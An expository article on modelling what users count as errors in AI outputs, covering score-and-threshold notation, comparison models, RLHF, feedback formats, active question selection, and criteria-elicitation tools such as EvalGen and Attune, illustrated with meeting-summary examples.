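# Modelling what users count as errors: inferring error criteria from feedback, comparisons and stated preferences

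## What it means to model a user's idea of an error

Modelling a user's idea of an error means using what they say and do about an AI system's outputs to infer the standard by which they decide that an output is wrong. People rarely write this standard down, but they give evidence of it in ratings, edits, complaints and choices between drafts. A *judgement* is any such act that carries information about an output's quality. An *error criterion* is a rule, stated or not, that the user applies in deciding that an output is wrong. The aim is a model that predicts whether this user would count a new output as an error. A developer can then test, filter or train a system against the user's standard.

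Many errors can be identified without modelling the user. If a meeting fixed a product launch for 21 May and the summary gives 12 May, the summary is wrong for every reader. But an accurate summary can still fail its reader. In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items*, Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues (2023) asked seven Microsoft employees to review AI-written recaps of their own meetings. One participant remembered a lot of discussion that ended in a decision to use a smaller dataset, but the recap mentioned none of it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of systems for scholarly question answering, describes similar omissions that left an answer plausible but unusable in practice. All ten experts in the study raised some form of incompleteness without being primed to. Other answers missed the question. One expert wanted to know how a project had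 reconciled its real-world and simulated data, and the system suggested ways to improve the simulation.

How much an omission or a mistake matters depends on the reader. Four of the seven Microsoft participants found that the recaps used the wrong pronoun for them. One thought this was minor, while others felt uncomfortable. Six complained of highlights that were irrelevant to them. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists variation in what readers find salient among the basic difficulties of summarising meetings.

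Seven people at one company are enough to show that such differences exist, but too few to show how common they are. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give a rough figure in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They extracted complaints and corrections from real conversations with chat models and had a language model judge whether acting on each one would improve the answer for other people asking the same question. It judged that 47.9% would. The rest depended on the user's taste or circumstances, such as when someone asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of 165 judgments. The figure is less certain than it looks, because the instructions treated "missing crucial information" as a fault for everyone, and readers often differ on what is crucial.

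### False outputs and rejected outputs

An output can be "wrong" in at least three senses: it is false, the user rejects it, or the user would reject it if fully informed, whatever they think of it now.

A user's reaction to an output may not match whether the output is true, or how the user would react after checking it. A user who missed the meeting may find the summary with the wrong launch date clear and accept it, but would reject it after checking the transcript. If the date is right but the user misremembers it, the user may reject a true summary, then withdraw the objection after checking. Some falsehoods do not bother even an informed reader. One of the Microsoft participants said that a recap contained errors but was useful anyway. Omissions are harder to deal with, because a reader who missed the meeting sees nothing on the page to show that something was left out.

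Acceptance is also weak evidence because users sometimes accept answers whose errors they haven't spotted. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that users tend to overestimate the reliability of AI answers, and that the style, wording and length of an explanation affect their confidence regardless of the answer's quality. A model that learns from raw acceptances will therefore pick up some of the user's blind spots along with the user's standards. For most purposes, a developer wants only the standards, meaning the verdicts the user would give when informed.

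### Scores and a threshold

A little notation makes the task precise. Write *x* for the request and *y* for the output. For a meeting summary, *x* is the transcript together with the user's instructions, and *y* is the summary. The *quality score* r(x, y) is a number for how good *y* is, for this user, as a reply to *x*. Nobody observes it directly. The *acceptability threshold* τ(x) is the score below which the user counts an output as an error. So:

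**y is an error for this user when r(x, y) < τ(x).**

The threshold depends on *x* because a user may be strict about the minutes of a board meeting and lax about the weekly catch-up.

In this example, a user reviews four AI-written summaries of the same meeting. The user wants the facts to be correct and every decision to appear, and dislikes long summaries but doesn't count length as an error. The threshold is 0, and the user has noticed every fault in the summaries. The scores are illustrative.

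| Summary | Description | r(x, y) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct, complete and long | 1.0 | Acceptable |
| B | Omits a decision | −0.5 | Error |
| C | Gives a wrong date | −1.5 | Error |
| D | Omits a decision and gives a wrong date | −3.0 | Error |

Only A is acceptable, but it is not ideal. Its length lowers its score, though not below the threshold, and a shorter summary with the same content would score higher than 1.0. B contains no false statements, so a fact-checker who looked only at its claims would pass it, but this user would reject it.

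Reducing a user's whole standard to one number is a strong assumption. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace it to the old idea that all preferences can be quantified, which some economists still dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes people who cannot rank two options, sometimes because they have not thought about it enough and sometimes because the advantages of each cannot be measured on a common scale. Our user might be unable to say whether a missing decision in one summary is worse than a wrong date in another, but the score r forces an answer. This may not do much harm if the task is only to recognise errors, because we only need to know which side of the threshold each summary falls on. It matters more for anyone deciding which error to fix first.

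### Four unknowns

To predict how the user will judge new summaries, a developer has to find out which criteria matter, how they combine, where the threshold for an error lies, and how these change with context.

Kirstein and colleagues built an evaluation method, P-MESA, to test whether a summary serves a particular reader. It has seven dimensions: factuality, completeness, relevance, goal alignment, priority structuring, fit to the reader's level of knowledge, and contextual framing. Only factuality is directly about truth. The researchers drew candidate dimensions from a review of 36 papers. After a trial with annotators, they merged two and dropped another, "personal preference", because it generalised poorly. Dropping it is reasonable in an instrument meant for many readers, but it removes a place where one reader's unusual but firm rule might have gone, such as a rule that action items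 must come first. A general list is a good source of guesses about a user's criteria, but the user may hold some that are not on it.

A *composition rule* turns verdicts on separate criteria into one overall verdict. In the example, the user adds faults together. The omission takes 1.5 off A's score, the wrong date takes off 2.5, and D, which has both faults, scores 4.0 below A. Another user might judge by the worst fault alone, which would give D a score of −1.5, the same as C. Both users accept A and reject the other three summaries, but they could disagree about other material. A summary with six trivial faults might fall below the threshold for the user who adds faults together and pass for the user who considers only the worst one.

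The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a preference compares one thing with another, whereas a word like "good" evaluates a thing by itself. "Error" is like "good" in this respect, so the user's ranking of the summaries, A over B over C over D, doesn't show where the errors begin. If the threshold had been −1, B would have passed, but the ranking would have been the same. Adding ten points to every score would also leave the ranking and the gaps between scores unchanged.

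What a user counts as an error depends partly on what they want the output for. Participants in a study by Asthana and colleagues liked a short list of highlights for quick reminders and for sharing decisions, and a longer summary in chapters for following how a discussion had gone. A change of purpose can add a criterion, make an existing fault weigh more, or move the threshold. The request *x* includes some of this context but usually leaves out much of it, which is why Kirstein and colleagues give their automatic evaluator a profile of the reader's role, knowledge, goals and interests. Preferences also change over time. Lambert and colleagues observe that the mathematics of reward assumes a function that returns the same value whenever the same situation recurs, while people's preferences drift.

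### Where the approach comes from

The idea of recovering a hidden scale from simple comparisons is about a century old. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered how to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. An observer shown the same pair on different occasions does not always give the same answer. Thurstone concluded that the perceived excellence of a specimen fluctuates around a most common value, and he used this variation to measure how far apart specimens are. If two specimens are close in quality, the observer's answers will be split, and if they are far apart, one will nearly always win. In the simplest version of the law, a specimen that wins half the time is equal in quality to the other, and one that wins 84% of the time is about 1.4 units better, where the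 unit is the spread in how a single specimen appears from one occasion to the next. The scale has no natural zero, which is the difficulty about thresholds again, so Thurstone picked one specimen and called its value zero.

Early in the twentieth century, economists gave up trying to measure pleasure and made preference their basic notion. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, with no reference to mental states, an approach that became known as revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not gone that far. The case of the user who files a false summary suggests a reason to hesitate. We can infer the user's standard from that choice only if we assume the user knew what the summary got wrong.

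In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model of comparisons that now dominates, in which the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their quality scores. It is closely related to Thurstone's model. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) explains both as models of people who choose the option they value most, where that value has a common part and a random private part. A normally distributed random part gives Thurstone's kind of model, and a logistic link between values and choices gives Bradley and Terry's.

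Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought comparisons to modern AI in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using them to teach behaviour to simulated robots and to programs playing Atari games. They were interested in tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it or write a formula for it. Someone reading a summary is in much the same position. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. A model learned to predict their choices, and the robot or game-playing program learned to do what the model scored highly, while contractors continued to compare new clips. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The contractors could also answer that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them, but they could not answer that both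 were bad.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is this procedure applied to language models. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and in RLHF the reward comes from a second model. Developers begin with a language model that can already do the task passably. They collect pairs of outputs for the same request and ask people which output in each pair is better. They then use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which takes in *x* and *y* and returns an estimate of r(x, y). Training pushes the estimate for the preferred output above the estimate for the other. The language model then generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) names PPO and GRPO as the typical algorithms, and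 describes a shortcut, DPO, that adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the original language model, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and optimising too hard for its score makes the outputs worse.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried the method on summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that about 80 contractors took part, and that a model trained on their comparisons summarized Reddit posts better than a model roughly nine times its size that had only imitated human-written summaries. The contractors tended to favour longer summaries, and the models converged on the greatest length allowed, which would have served our user, who dislikes length, poorly. *A Survey of Reinforcement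 Learning For Economics* (2026) notes more generally that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral "human preference". The score reflects whose comparisons were included and how the fitting procedure weighted them.

OpenAI stated that the method optimises for a notion of good behaviour that somebody already has, and does not determine what that notion should be. In the summarisation project, the notion came from the researchers, who explained to the contractors what they meant by a good summary and monitored how far the contractors agreed with them. The comparisons used to train the reward model recorded which of two summaries was better, but not whether the better one was good enough.

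## Choosing which judgements to ask for

A user will review only so many summaries before losing patience, so a developer has to decide what to ask about each one. If the user simply accepts or rejects a summary, the answer bears directly on the threshold but leaves open which fault decided it. If the user writes a sentence of explanation, the developer may learn the fault, but the user has more work to do. Seven kinds of judgement are in common use:

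| Judgement | What it reveals | Cost to the user | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Which side of the threshold the output is on | Reading one output | Which criterion decided it, and how close the call was |
| Numerical rating | Roughly how good the output is; the composition rule, if some outputs have one fault and others several | Reading one output and settling on a number | Which criterion decided it, and which numbers mean "unacceptable" |
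| Comparison | Which of two outputs is better; which criterion weighs more, if each output has a different fault | Reading two outputs | The threshold |
| Comparison with a degree of strength | The same, and perhaps the size of the gap | Reading two outputs and weighing the gap | The threshold |
| Best of several | That one output beats all the others shown | Reading every output | The order of the rest, and the threshold unless the user can reject them all |
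| Marked span | Where a fault is, which points to the criterion | Rereading closely | Omissions |
| Free text | The criterion itself, and sometimes the context in which it applies | Putting the complaint into words | How much the fault counts, and any faults the user didn't mention |

A single answer seldom shows how a user's standard changes with context, so the developer has to ask about different meetings and purposes or rely on the user to mention the change in a comment.

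*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, gives the example of a summary that omits a passage's point about the ethics of AI. A reviewer might score it 1 for fluency and 0.7 for relevance, or might write "Misses the ethical concerns." The comment identifies the problem, while the 0.7 only indicates that there is one. The survey also describes a scheme in which professional translators mark the faulty words and give each error a type and a severity. Severity ratings help to estimate the user's threshold for rejecting an output, since a user might reject one with a single major error but tolerate several minor ones. Our user could mark the wrong date in summary C this way, but summary B leaves out a decision, so there are no faulty words to mark. A developer could instead let the user mark the passage in the transcript that the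 summary should have covered.

Rating scales add some noise, because a borderline output may get a 3 one day and a 4 the next. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on judging generated video, describes this problem and cites an earlier project in which annotators instead answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions, with about 89% agreement. But a checklist only works if somebody already knows which questions to ask.

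There is little evidence that comparisons save time, though they are popular partly because researchers assume that people find them easier than scores. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about ten seconds to rate an image caption, much of it spent reading, and were not significantly faster at comparing captions. Their comparisons were more reliable than their ratings, though, and they found comparing more natural. Meeting summaries are much longer than captions, so a user may well take longer to read and compare two than to rate one.

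Hurrying the user to get more answers can yield less information. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), when attention is low, the information in each comparison grows with the square of the attention the user gives it. If so, a user who answers twice as many questions with half the attention provides half as much information in total. The same paper shows that comparisons alone cannot separate quality from attention and default habits. If our user picks B over C half the time, the two summaries may be equally bad, or the user may be skimming.

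### Judgements as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, found a common form for these very different judgements. They wrote about robots that learn from people, but the idea carries over to text. A person giving a judgement picks one option from a set, and picks an option more often the better it is. The developer has to specify what the options were and which output each one stands for. Then the probability that the user picks option *c* is:

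**P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))**

r(c) is the quality score of the output that *c* stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. The user picks at random when β = 0 and nearly always picks the best option when β is very large.

With β = 1 and the example's scores (1.0 for A, −0.5 for B, −1.5 for C and −3.0 for D), a user asked for the best of the four picks A 76% of the time, B 17%, C 6% and D 1%. A user asked to choose between B and C picks B 73% of the time. With only two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. A well-chosen pair can also test the composition rule. A user who adds faults together picks C over D 82% of the time, while a user who judges by the worst fault alone scores C and D equally and picks at random.

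An accept-or-reject question shows the user only one output, so it is less obvious what the user compares it with. Jeon and colleagues draw on studies in which people rewarded or punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore treat a punishment as choosing the expected behaviour over the actual behaviour. The threshold is then the score of the output the user expected. With a threshold of 0, our user accepts A 73% of the time and B 38%. Because the threshold depends on expectations, a user who gets used to good summaries may start rejecting ones they would have accepted before.

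When a user marks a span, they choose it from all the passages they could have marked. Marking the worst of eight sentences can give us up to three bits of information, where one bit is what we learn from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A user who writes a comment is choosing from everything they could have said, so what they didn't say helps us interpret it. For example, an empty summary would comply with "leave out the small talk", but a user who wanted an empty summary would have asked for one.

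Once every judgement has this form, a developer can estimate one set of quality scores from several kinds of judgement by multiplying their probabilities. Each kind can have its own β, since people may be more reliable at comparing than at rating. The multiplication assumes that the judgements are independent given the scores.

Jeon and colleagues don't expect every kind of feedback to fit, and they warn that a developer can misidentify the user's options when they are only implied. Suppose the "reject" button opens a form that the user has to fill in. The user's options are then to accept B or to reject it and fill in the form, and a busy user may accept. A developer who forgets about the form will conclude that omissions are fine.

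Some evidence suggests that judgements about whole classes of output are worth asking for. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback on ten simulated control tasks, such as walking and driving. Descriptions, which scored a group of similar situations instead of a single attempt, generally worked best or close to it. The nearest equivalent for our user would be a remark like "summaries that leave out a decision are bad". However, the researchers computed all the feedback from the true reward, and a real user might find general remarks much harder to get right than a verdict on one summary.

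### Whether to ask how much better

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) proved in *When Less Is More* that, under certain assumptions, a developer recovers the ranking of a set of items more accurately by treating "A is much better than B" as just "A is better than B", even though the degree of preference seems to add information.

In their model, an answer *k* is positive if the first item wins and negative if the second wins, and its size is the stated strength. If γ is the quality gap between the items, the probability of *k* is proportional to exp(φ(±γ) + ψ(k)), with +γ when the first item wins and −γ when the second does. φ is an increasing function, and ψ sets how common each degree of strength is. Because the gap and the strength are in separate terms, the gap affects only which item wins, and the stated strength adds no information about the gap once we know the winner.

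The ranking method adds up the answers. Suppose the user compares B and C three times on a three-step scale, and twice says that B is slightly better (+1 each) and once that C is much better (−3). The total is −1, which puts C ahead, although B won two of the three comparisons. If the strengths are only noise, counting wins is safer. Xu and colleagues showed that counting wins is always more accurate with enough comparisons. In their simulations with 10 or 20 items and 100 to 500 comparisons per pair, it did better in every setting.

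They also tested the idea on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, by treating the difference between a user's ratings of two films as a graded comparison. Counting wins in 70% of the comparisons predicted the rest better than summing the rating differences. The test somewhat favours counting wins, because it checks only which film a person preferred, not by how much. The strengths of preference were also calculated from separate ratings, so they may differ from the answers people would give if asked "how much better?"

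However, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites results in which graded comparisons worked better than binary ones. The disagreement probably depends on whether users state stronger preferences when the gap between two summaries is larger. If our user says "much better" more often for A over D than for A over B, the degrees contain information that the model of Xu and colleagues rules out. No single user will compare the same two summaries 100 times, so the theorem is more relevant to data pooled from many people. A developer can record the degrees, fit the data with and without them, and keep whichever version better predicts new judgements. If the degrees don't help, the only loss is the effort the user put into giving them.

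### How many candidates to show

Showing more candidates per question lets us learn more from each answer. If our user picks the best of the four summaries, A, we learn that it beats the other three. If the user also picks the worst, D, we learn that B and C both beat D. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) points out that naming the best and worst of four settles five of the six pairs. Only B against C remains open. The user reads four summaries, whereas comparing the five pairs separately would take ten readings.

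Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied how large the set should be. In their setup, someone picks the best of *N* candidates, and a reward model learns from that winner paired with one of the losers. A larger *N* makes the winner better and the target scores easier to tell apart. But the winners then all come from the top of the range, so the data contains few comparisons between middling outputs. They therefore recommend a large *N* when labels are scarce and a small one when labels are plentiful. On synthetic data, *N* = 2 matched or beat larger sets once there were 8,192 labels, and with 131,072 labels it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than *N* = 8.

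On real prompts, 2,048 questions with 16 candidates each gave the same accuracy as 8,192 questions with two. The first design uses a quarter as many questions, but someone who reads every candidate has to read twice as many outputs, 32,768 instead of 16,384. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the extra work is modest because a knockout tournament finds the best of *N* in about log₂ *N* comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. With 16 candidates, the tournament takes four rounds and 15 comparisons. Their analysis also assumes that the judge always finds the best candidate, and in the test on real prompts the judge was another reward model. For long texts and human readers, small sets seem the better choice.

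The choice of candidates also matters. Pukdee and colleagues found that two outputs are easier to separate when the pool contains many others that fall between them in quality. In an experiment on harmful and acceptable replies, adding lower-scoring replies to the pool improved accuracy most, and adding high-scoring ones reduced it sharply. A developer looking for a user's threshold should likewise include plenty of mediocre summaries, since a pool of excellent ones contains few borderline cases.

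### Mixing ratings and comparisons

A rating places an output roughly on the scale but doesn't separate similar outputs well. Comparisons can separate them, but early on a developer doesn't know which outputs are similar and wastes questions on pairs that are clearly different.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents a method that chooses between the two while searching for the best few items in a large pool on a limited budget. The method treats a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as a comparison with a fixed threshold, which makes it equivalent to an accept-or-reject question. After each answer, it updates its estimates of all the scores and picks the question that should reduce the relevant uncertainty most for its cost.

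They tested it in simulations with 10 to 160 items and a budget of four units per item. Each rating used one unit and was right 75% of the time, while each comparison used two or three units and was right 85% of the time. The program spent most of the first half of the budget on ratings, then gradually moved to comparisons between items near the cut-off. With ratings alone, the shortfall in the quality of the chosen items was 1.34 to 15.9 times as large as with the mixture. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when each comparison used two units. When each used three, the shortfall grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixture.

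A fixed rule can provide much of the benefit of the full method. Using half the budget for ratings and then letting the program choose only among comparisons did worse than the full method in 22 of 24 settings, but never by more than 29%. Mixing ratings and comparisons does not always help. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) reports one simulated setting in which ratings, comparisons and a mixture recovered the scores about equally well, and another in which the mixture did best.

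Goldberger and Rudi deliberately don't count the information that ratings give about the general level of the items, because raising every score equally doesn't change which few are best. They also take the rating threshold as known. When modelling errors, however, the level matters a great deal, because a summary is an error only if it falls below the threshold. A developer should therefore change their method in one respect and keep asking accept-or-reject questions about borderline summaries to the end, even after comparisons have settled their order.

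### Picking the next question

The usual way to choose a question is by *expected information gain*, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty on average. Let *h* be a hypothesis about the user, b(h) the current belief in it, and p(a | h, q) the probability of answer *a* to question *q* if *h* is true. Then:

**gain(q) = Σₕ b(h) Σₐ p(a | h, q) · log₂ [ p(a | h, q) / p(a | q) ]**

The term p(a | q) is the probability of the answer averaged over the hypotheses, weighted by how strongly each is believed. A question scores well when the hypotheses make confident and conflicting predictions about the answer.

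Suppose a developer has two equally likely hypotheses, that a user counts omissions as errors or that the user counts only wrong facts. The user accepts B 10% of the time under the first hypothesis and 90% under the second. The overall chance of acceptance is therefore 50%, and the expected information gain from asking about B is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If the user rejects B, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%. The user accepts A 90% of the time under both hypotheses, so asking about A would provide no information about which hypothesis is true.

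Asking a user to compare a complete summary with one that leaves something out may not reveal whether they count omissions as errors. A user who counts only wrong facts as errors may still prefer complete summaries, and would then pick the complete one just as often as a user who counts omissions. A question can also be useless even when nobody can predict the answer. If the user would choose between two summaries at random under both hypotheses, the answer is as uncertain as it could be, but we can't use it to judge which hypothesis is true.

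Some questions take longer to answer than others, so it makes sense to divide the gain by the time the answer takes. We can use the same calculation to choose between kinds of question. In Jeon and colleagues' simulated tasks, it favoured demonstrations at first, when little was known, and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. For our user, a demonstration would mean writing a summary, which is informative but slow.

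A simpler approach is to ask only questions whose answer could change the current decision. Goldberger and Rudi found that this often stalls, because one yes-or-no answer may be too weak to change a selection that is still far from certain. Different measures of uncertainty can favour different questions. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to compare several ways to choose the next pair. Choosing pairs by their uncertainty worked best when answers had low or moderate noise. When answers were very noisy, choosing the pair most likely to spread the estimated scores apart gave better rankings.

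### When the true criterion is not on the list

Expected information gain only distinguishes between hypotheses the developer has thought of. Suppose our user really cares whether the action items come first. B puts them first and A doesn't, so the user usually accepts B and rejects A.

The developer, who is still choosing between omissions and wrong facts, asks about summary B. The user accepts it, and the developer's belief that only wrong facts are errors rises to 90%. It rises to 99% when the user accepts a similar summary. The expected gain from another such question falls from 0.53 bits to 0.21 after the first answer and 0.03 after the second, so the developer stops asking and is left with the wrong conclusion, even though the user answered honestly both times.

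A question about A would have exposed the mistake, but its expected gain was zero because both hypotheses predicted the same answer. Even if the developer had asked, a rejection had a 10% chance under both hypotheses, so it would not have changed the developer's beliefs. The developer would notice the problem only by checking whether the answers were improbable under every hypothesis on the list.

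One remedy is to add a third hypothesis, "something else", which predicts acceptance half the time for any summary. If its starting probability is 10%, a rejection of A raises it to 36%, and a rejection of another accurate and complete summary raises it to 74%, which would be a good time to ask the user for a comment. But the expected gain from asking about A is still only 0.06 bits, compared with 0.48 for B, so the developer should also choose some questions at random. Jayasinghe and colleagues also use random selection in their proof that the estimates converge, although the proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

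Goldberger and Rudi tested a milder version of the problem, in which the list of possibilities was right but the assumed reliability of the evaluators was wrong. In 16 of 18 cases, the shortfall changed by between −9% and +27%. The other two increases, of 41% and 74%, came when evaluators were *more* accurate than the program assumed. Good items collected thumbs-up faster than predicted, so the program rated them as exceptionally good, began comparing them too early and neglected the rest of the pool. Jeon and colleagues warn that learning from feedback with a wrong model of the person can produce a worse result than using a standard that a designer writes by hand.

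## Helping users state their criteria

A developer can only ask good questions about criteria that are already on the list. Asking users for their rules is the obvious way to fill it, and most users can name some. But the rules they write down are incomplete and sometimes contradict the verdicts they give later.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had people write a short paragraph about which email addresses a program should accept as valid. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A language model given these paragraphs predicted each writer's verdicts slightly worse than one given no information about the writer, though the difference may be noise.

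Omissions are easier to see in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026). Five dietitians and five maths teachers wrote criteria for AI answers to three requests in their field, first from the request alone and then after reading three answers to it. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote precise rules about sugar, fibre and protein, but none about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 4.2 rules each about ease of understanding. The teachers wrote no rules about layout until they had read the answers, when they wrote an average of 1.8 each.

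Alternating between outputs and rules works better. The developer shows the user some outputs, collects a grade for each and a reason for each rejection, and proposes criteria that would explain the grades. The user edits the criteria, then grades again and revisits any old grades that conflict with the new list. Suppose our user rejects summary B because "we agreed to drop a supplier and it isn't here". The developer proposes "every decision must appear", and the user changes this to "every decision that affects someone's work must appear". A program that inferred a rule from the grades without asking the user would have no way to get this correction.

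### EvalGen and its measures

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a version of this procedure into a tool called EvalGen, which helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt that produces the outputs and suggests criteria in plain language. The user edits, deletes and adds to them. Users can also write their own criteria, or grade at least five outputs before seeing any suggestions.
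2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks that return "pass" or "fail". A check is either a short program or a set of instructions for a *judge model*, a language model that grades outputs in a person's place.
3. While the checks run, the user gives outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches the user's grades, and reports how well the whole set matches them.

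EvalGen alternates between showing outputs that are probably bad and outputs that are probably good. It rates an output as probably bad if it fails checks that most other outputs pass. When the researchers picked 16 outputs at random instead, the quality of the resulting checks varied widely from trial to trial.

Three measures describe how well a set of checks matches the user. "Bad" and "good" refer to the user's own grades:

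**coverage = bad outputs that fail at least one check / all bad outputs**

**false failure rate = good outputs that fail at least one check / all good outputs**

**alignment = 2 · coverage · (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)**

Bad outputs that pass every check are *false acceptances*, and good outputs that fail one are *false alarms*. Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate, so it is low if either term is low, and a check that fails every output has zero alignment despite perfect coverage.

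The four meeting summaries show how one wrong criterion can undermine a set of criteria. A check for missing decisions catches B and D but not C, so coverage is 2/3, the false failure rate is 0 and alignment is 0.8. Adding a check for wrong dates catches C and raises alignment to 1. If the developer then adds a length limit because the user has complained about long summaries, the limit fails A, the only good summary. Coverage is still 1, but the false failure rate rises to 1 and alignment drops to 0.

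Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen on two kinds of GPT-3.5-Turbo output, notes extracted from medical conversations and product descriptions for online shops. They compared it with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without human help. SPADE had the grades for every output, while EvalGen had 16 per task.

| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
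| Checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

On product descriptions, EvalGen flagged about 36 of the 49 bad outputs, but it also flagged about 20 of the 51 good ones, so over a third of the outputs it flagged were good. On medical notes, EvalGen and SPADE both missed two-thirds of the bad outputs, though EvalGen used fewer checks.

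It is hard to tell how much of the gain on products came from better criteria. SPADE checked for negative remarks with a program it wrote to search for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen used a judge model to check that the whole description was positive. The researchers also chose the criteria and graded the outputs themselves. They already knew what they wanted, whereas an ordinary user may not.

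### Criteria that change during grading

Nine practitioners who build products with language models then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Their task was to check a model that picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. They typically removed some and added one or two of their own.

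People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Several participants realised they needed to change earlier grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. A model trained on those grades would learn a rule the user no longer believed in.

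Participants sometimes meant different things by the same criterion. All of them had a rule against hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore any company named only in a hashtag, such as #Nike. Another was happy for the model to list Nike without the # symbol. EvalGen gave both of them a check that looked for the symbol, which suited only the second person. More grading would not have helped the first, because all the candidate checks looked for the symbol.

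Participants disagreed about whether the final checks matched their grades. On a scale from 1 to 7, the answers ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues think the scores were low mainly because people were still unsure of their own criteria. The interface may have made this worse, because users had to finish a round before they could add a criterion.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo are now very old models, and current ones would write better checks, so EvalGen's coverage figures are a poor guide to what a developer would get today. But even with a stronger model, users would still change their minds, and a criterion with two possible meanings would still be ambiguous.

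### Later tools

Users still discover their criteria a few at a time when they work with newer models. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) observed this in 12 practitioners who used chat to correct a model's scores for essays, CVs and other records. The researchers then built Attune, which uses GPT-4.1 to propose criteria from the records. The model compares pairs of records and generates reasons for preferring one, and Attune merges the reasons into a list that the user can edit.

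Of the eight experts who tried Attune, five added one or two criteria to its list and five deleted between one and three. An emergency surgeon, for instance, added the patient's age because losing blood is more serious for a child. The experts rarely returned to the list after first checking it. This may be because a list drawn from many records leaves less to discover, but each expert had only 35 to 40 minutes, and a plausible list is easy to accept. Some were reassured that the list was complete when a criterion they added matched none of the records, although this showed only that one extra criterion was unnecessary. Attune also can't propose a criterion that none of the records reveal. For example, if every summary of a meeting leaves out the same decision, comparing the summaries won't reveal the omission.

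Users can clarify a criterion with examples. In *Evalet* (2025), a tool that breaks outputs into fragments, users can attach fragments to a criterion as good examples, bad examples or things to ignore, then rerun the evaluation to check whether the judge model applies the criterion as intended. This might have resolved the confusion about hashtags. Seeing a judge model's verdicts can also help people notice vague wording. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a project in which experts reviewed a chatbot's outputs alongside a judge model's ratings, and their criteria became more descriptive during the review.

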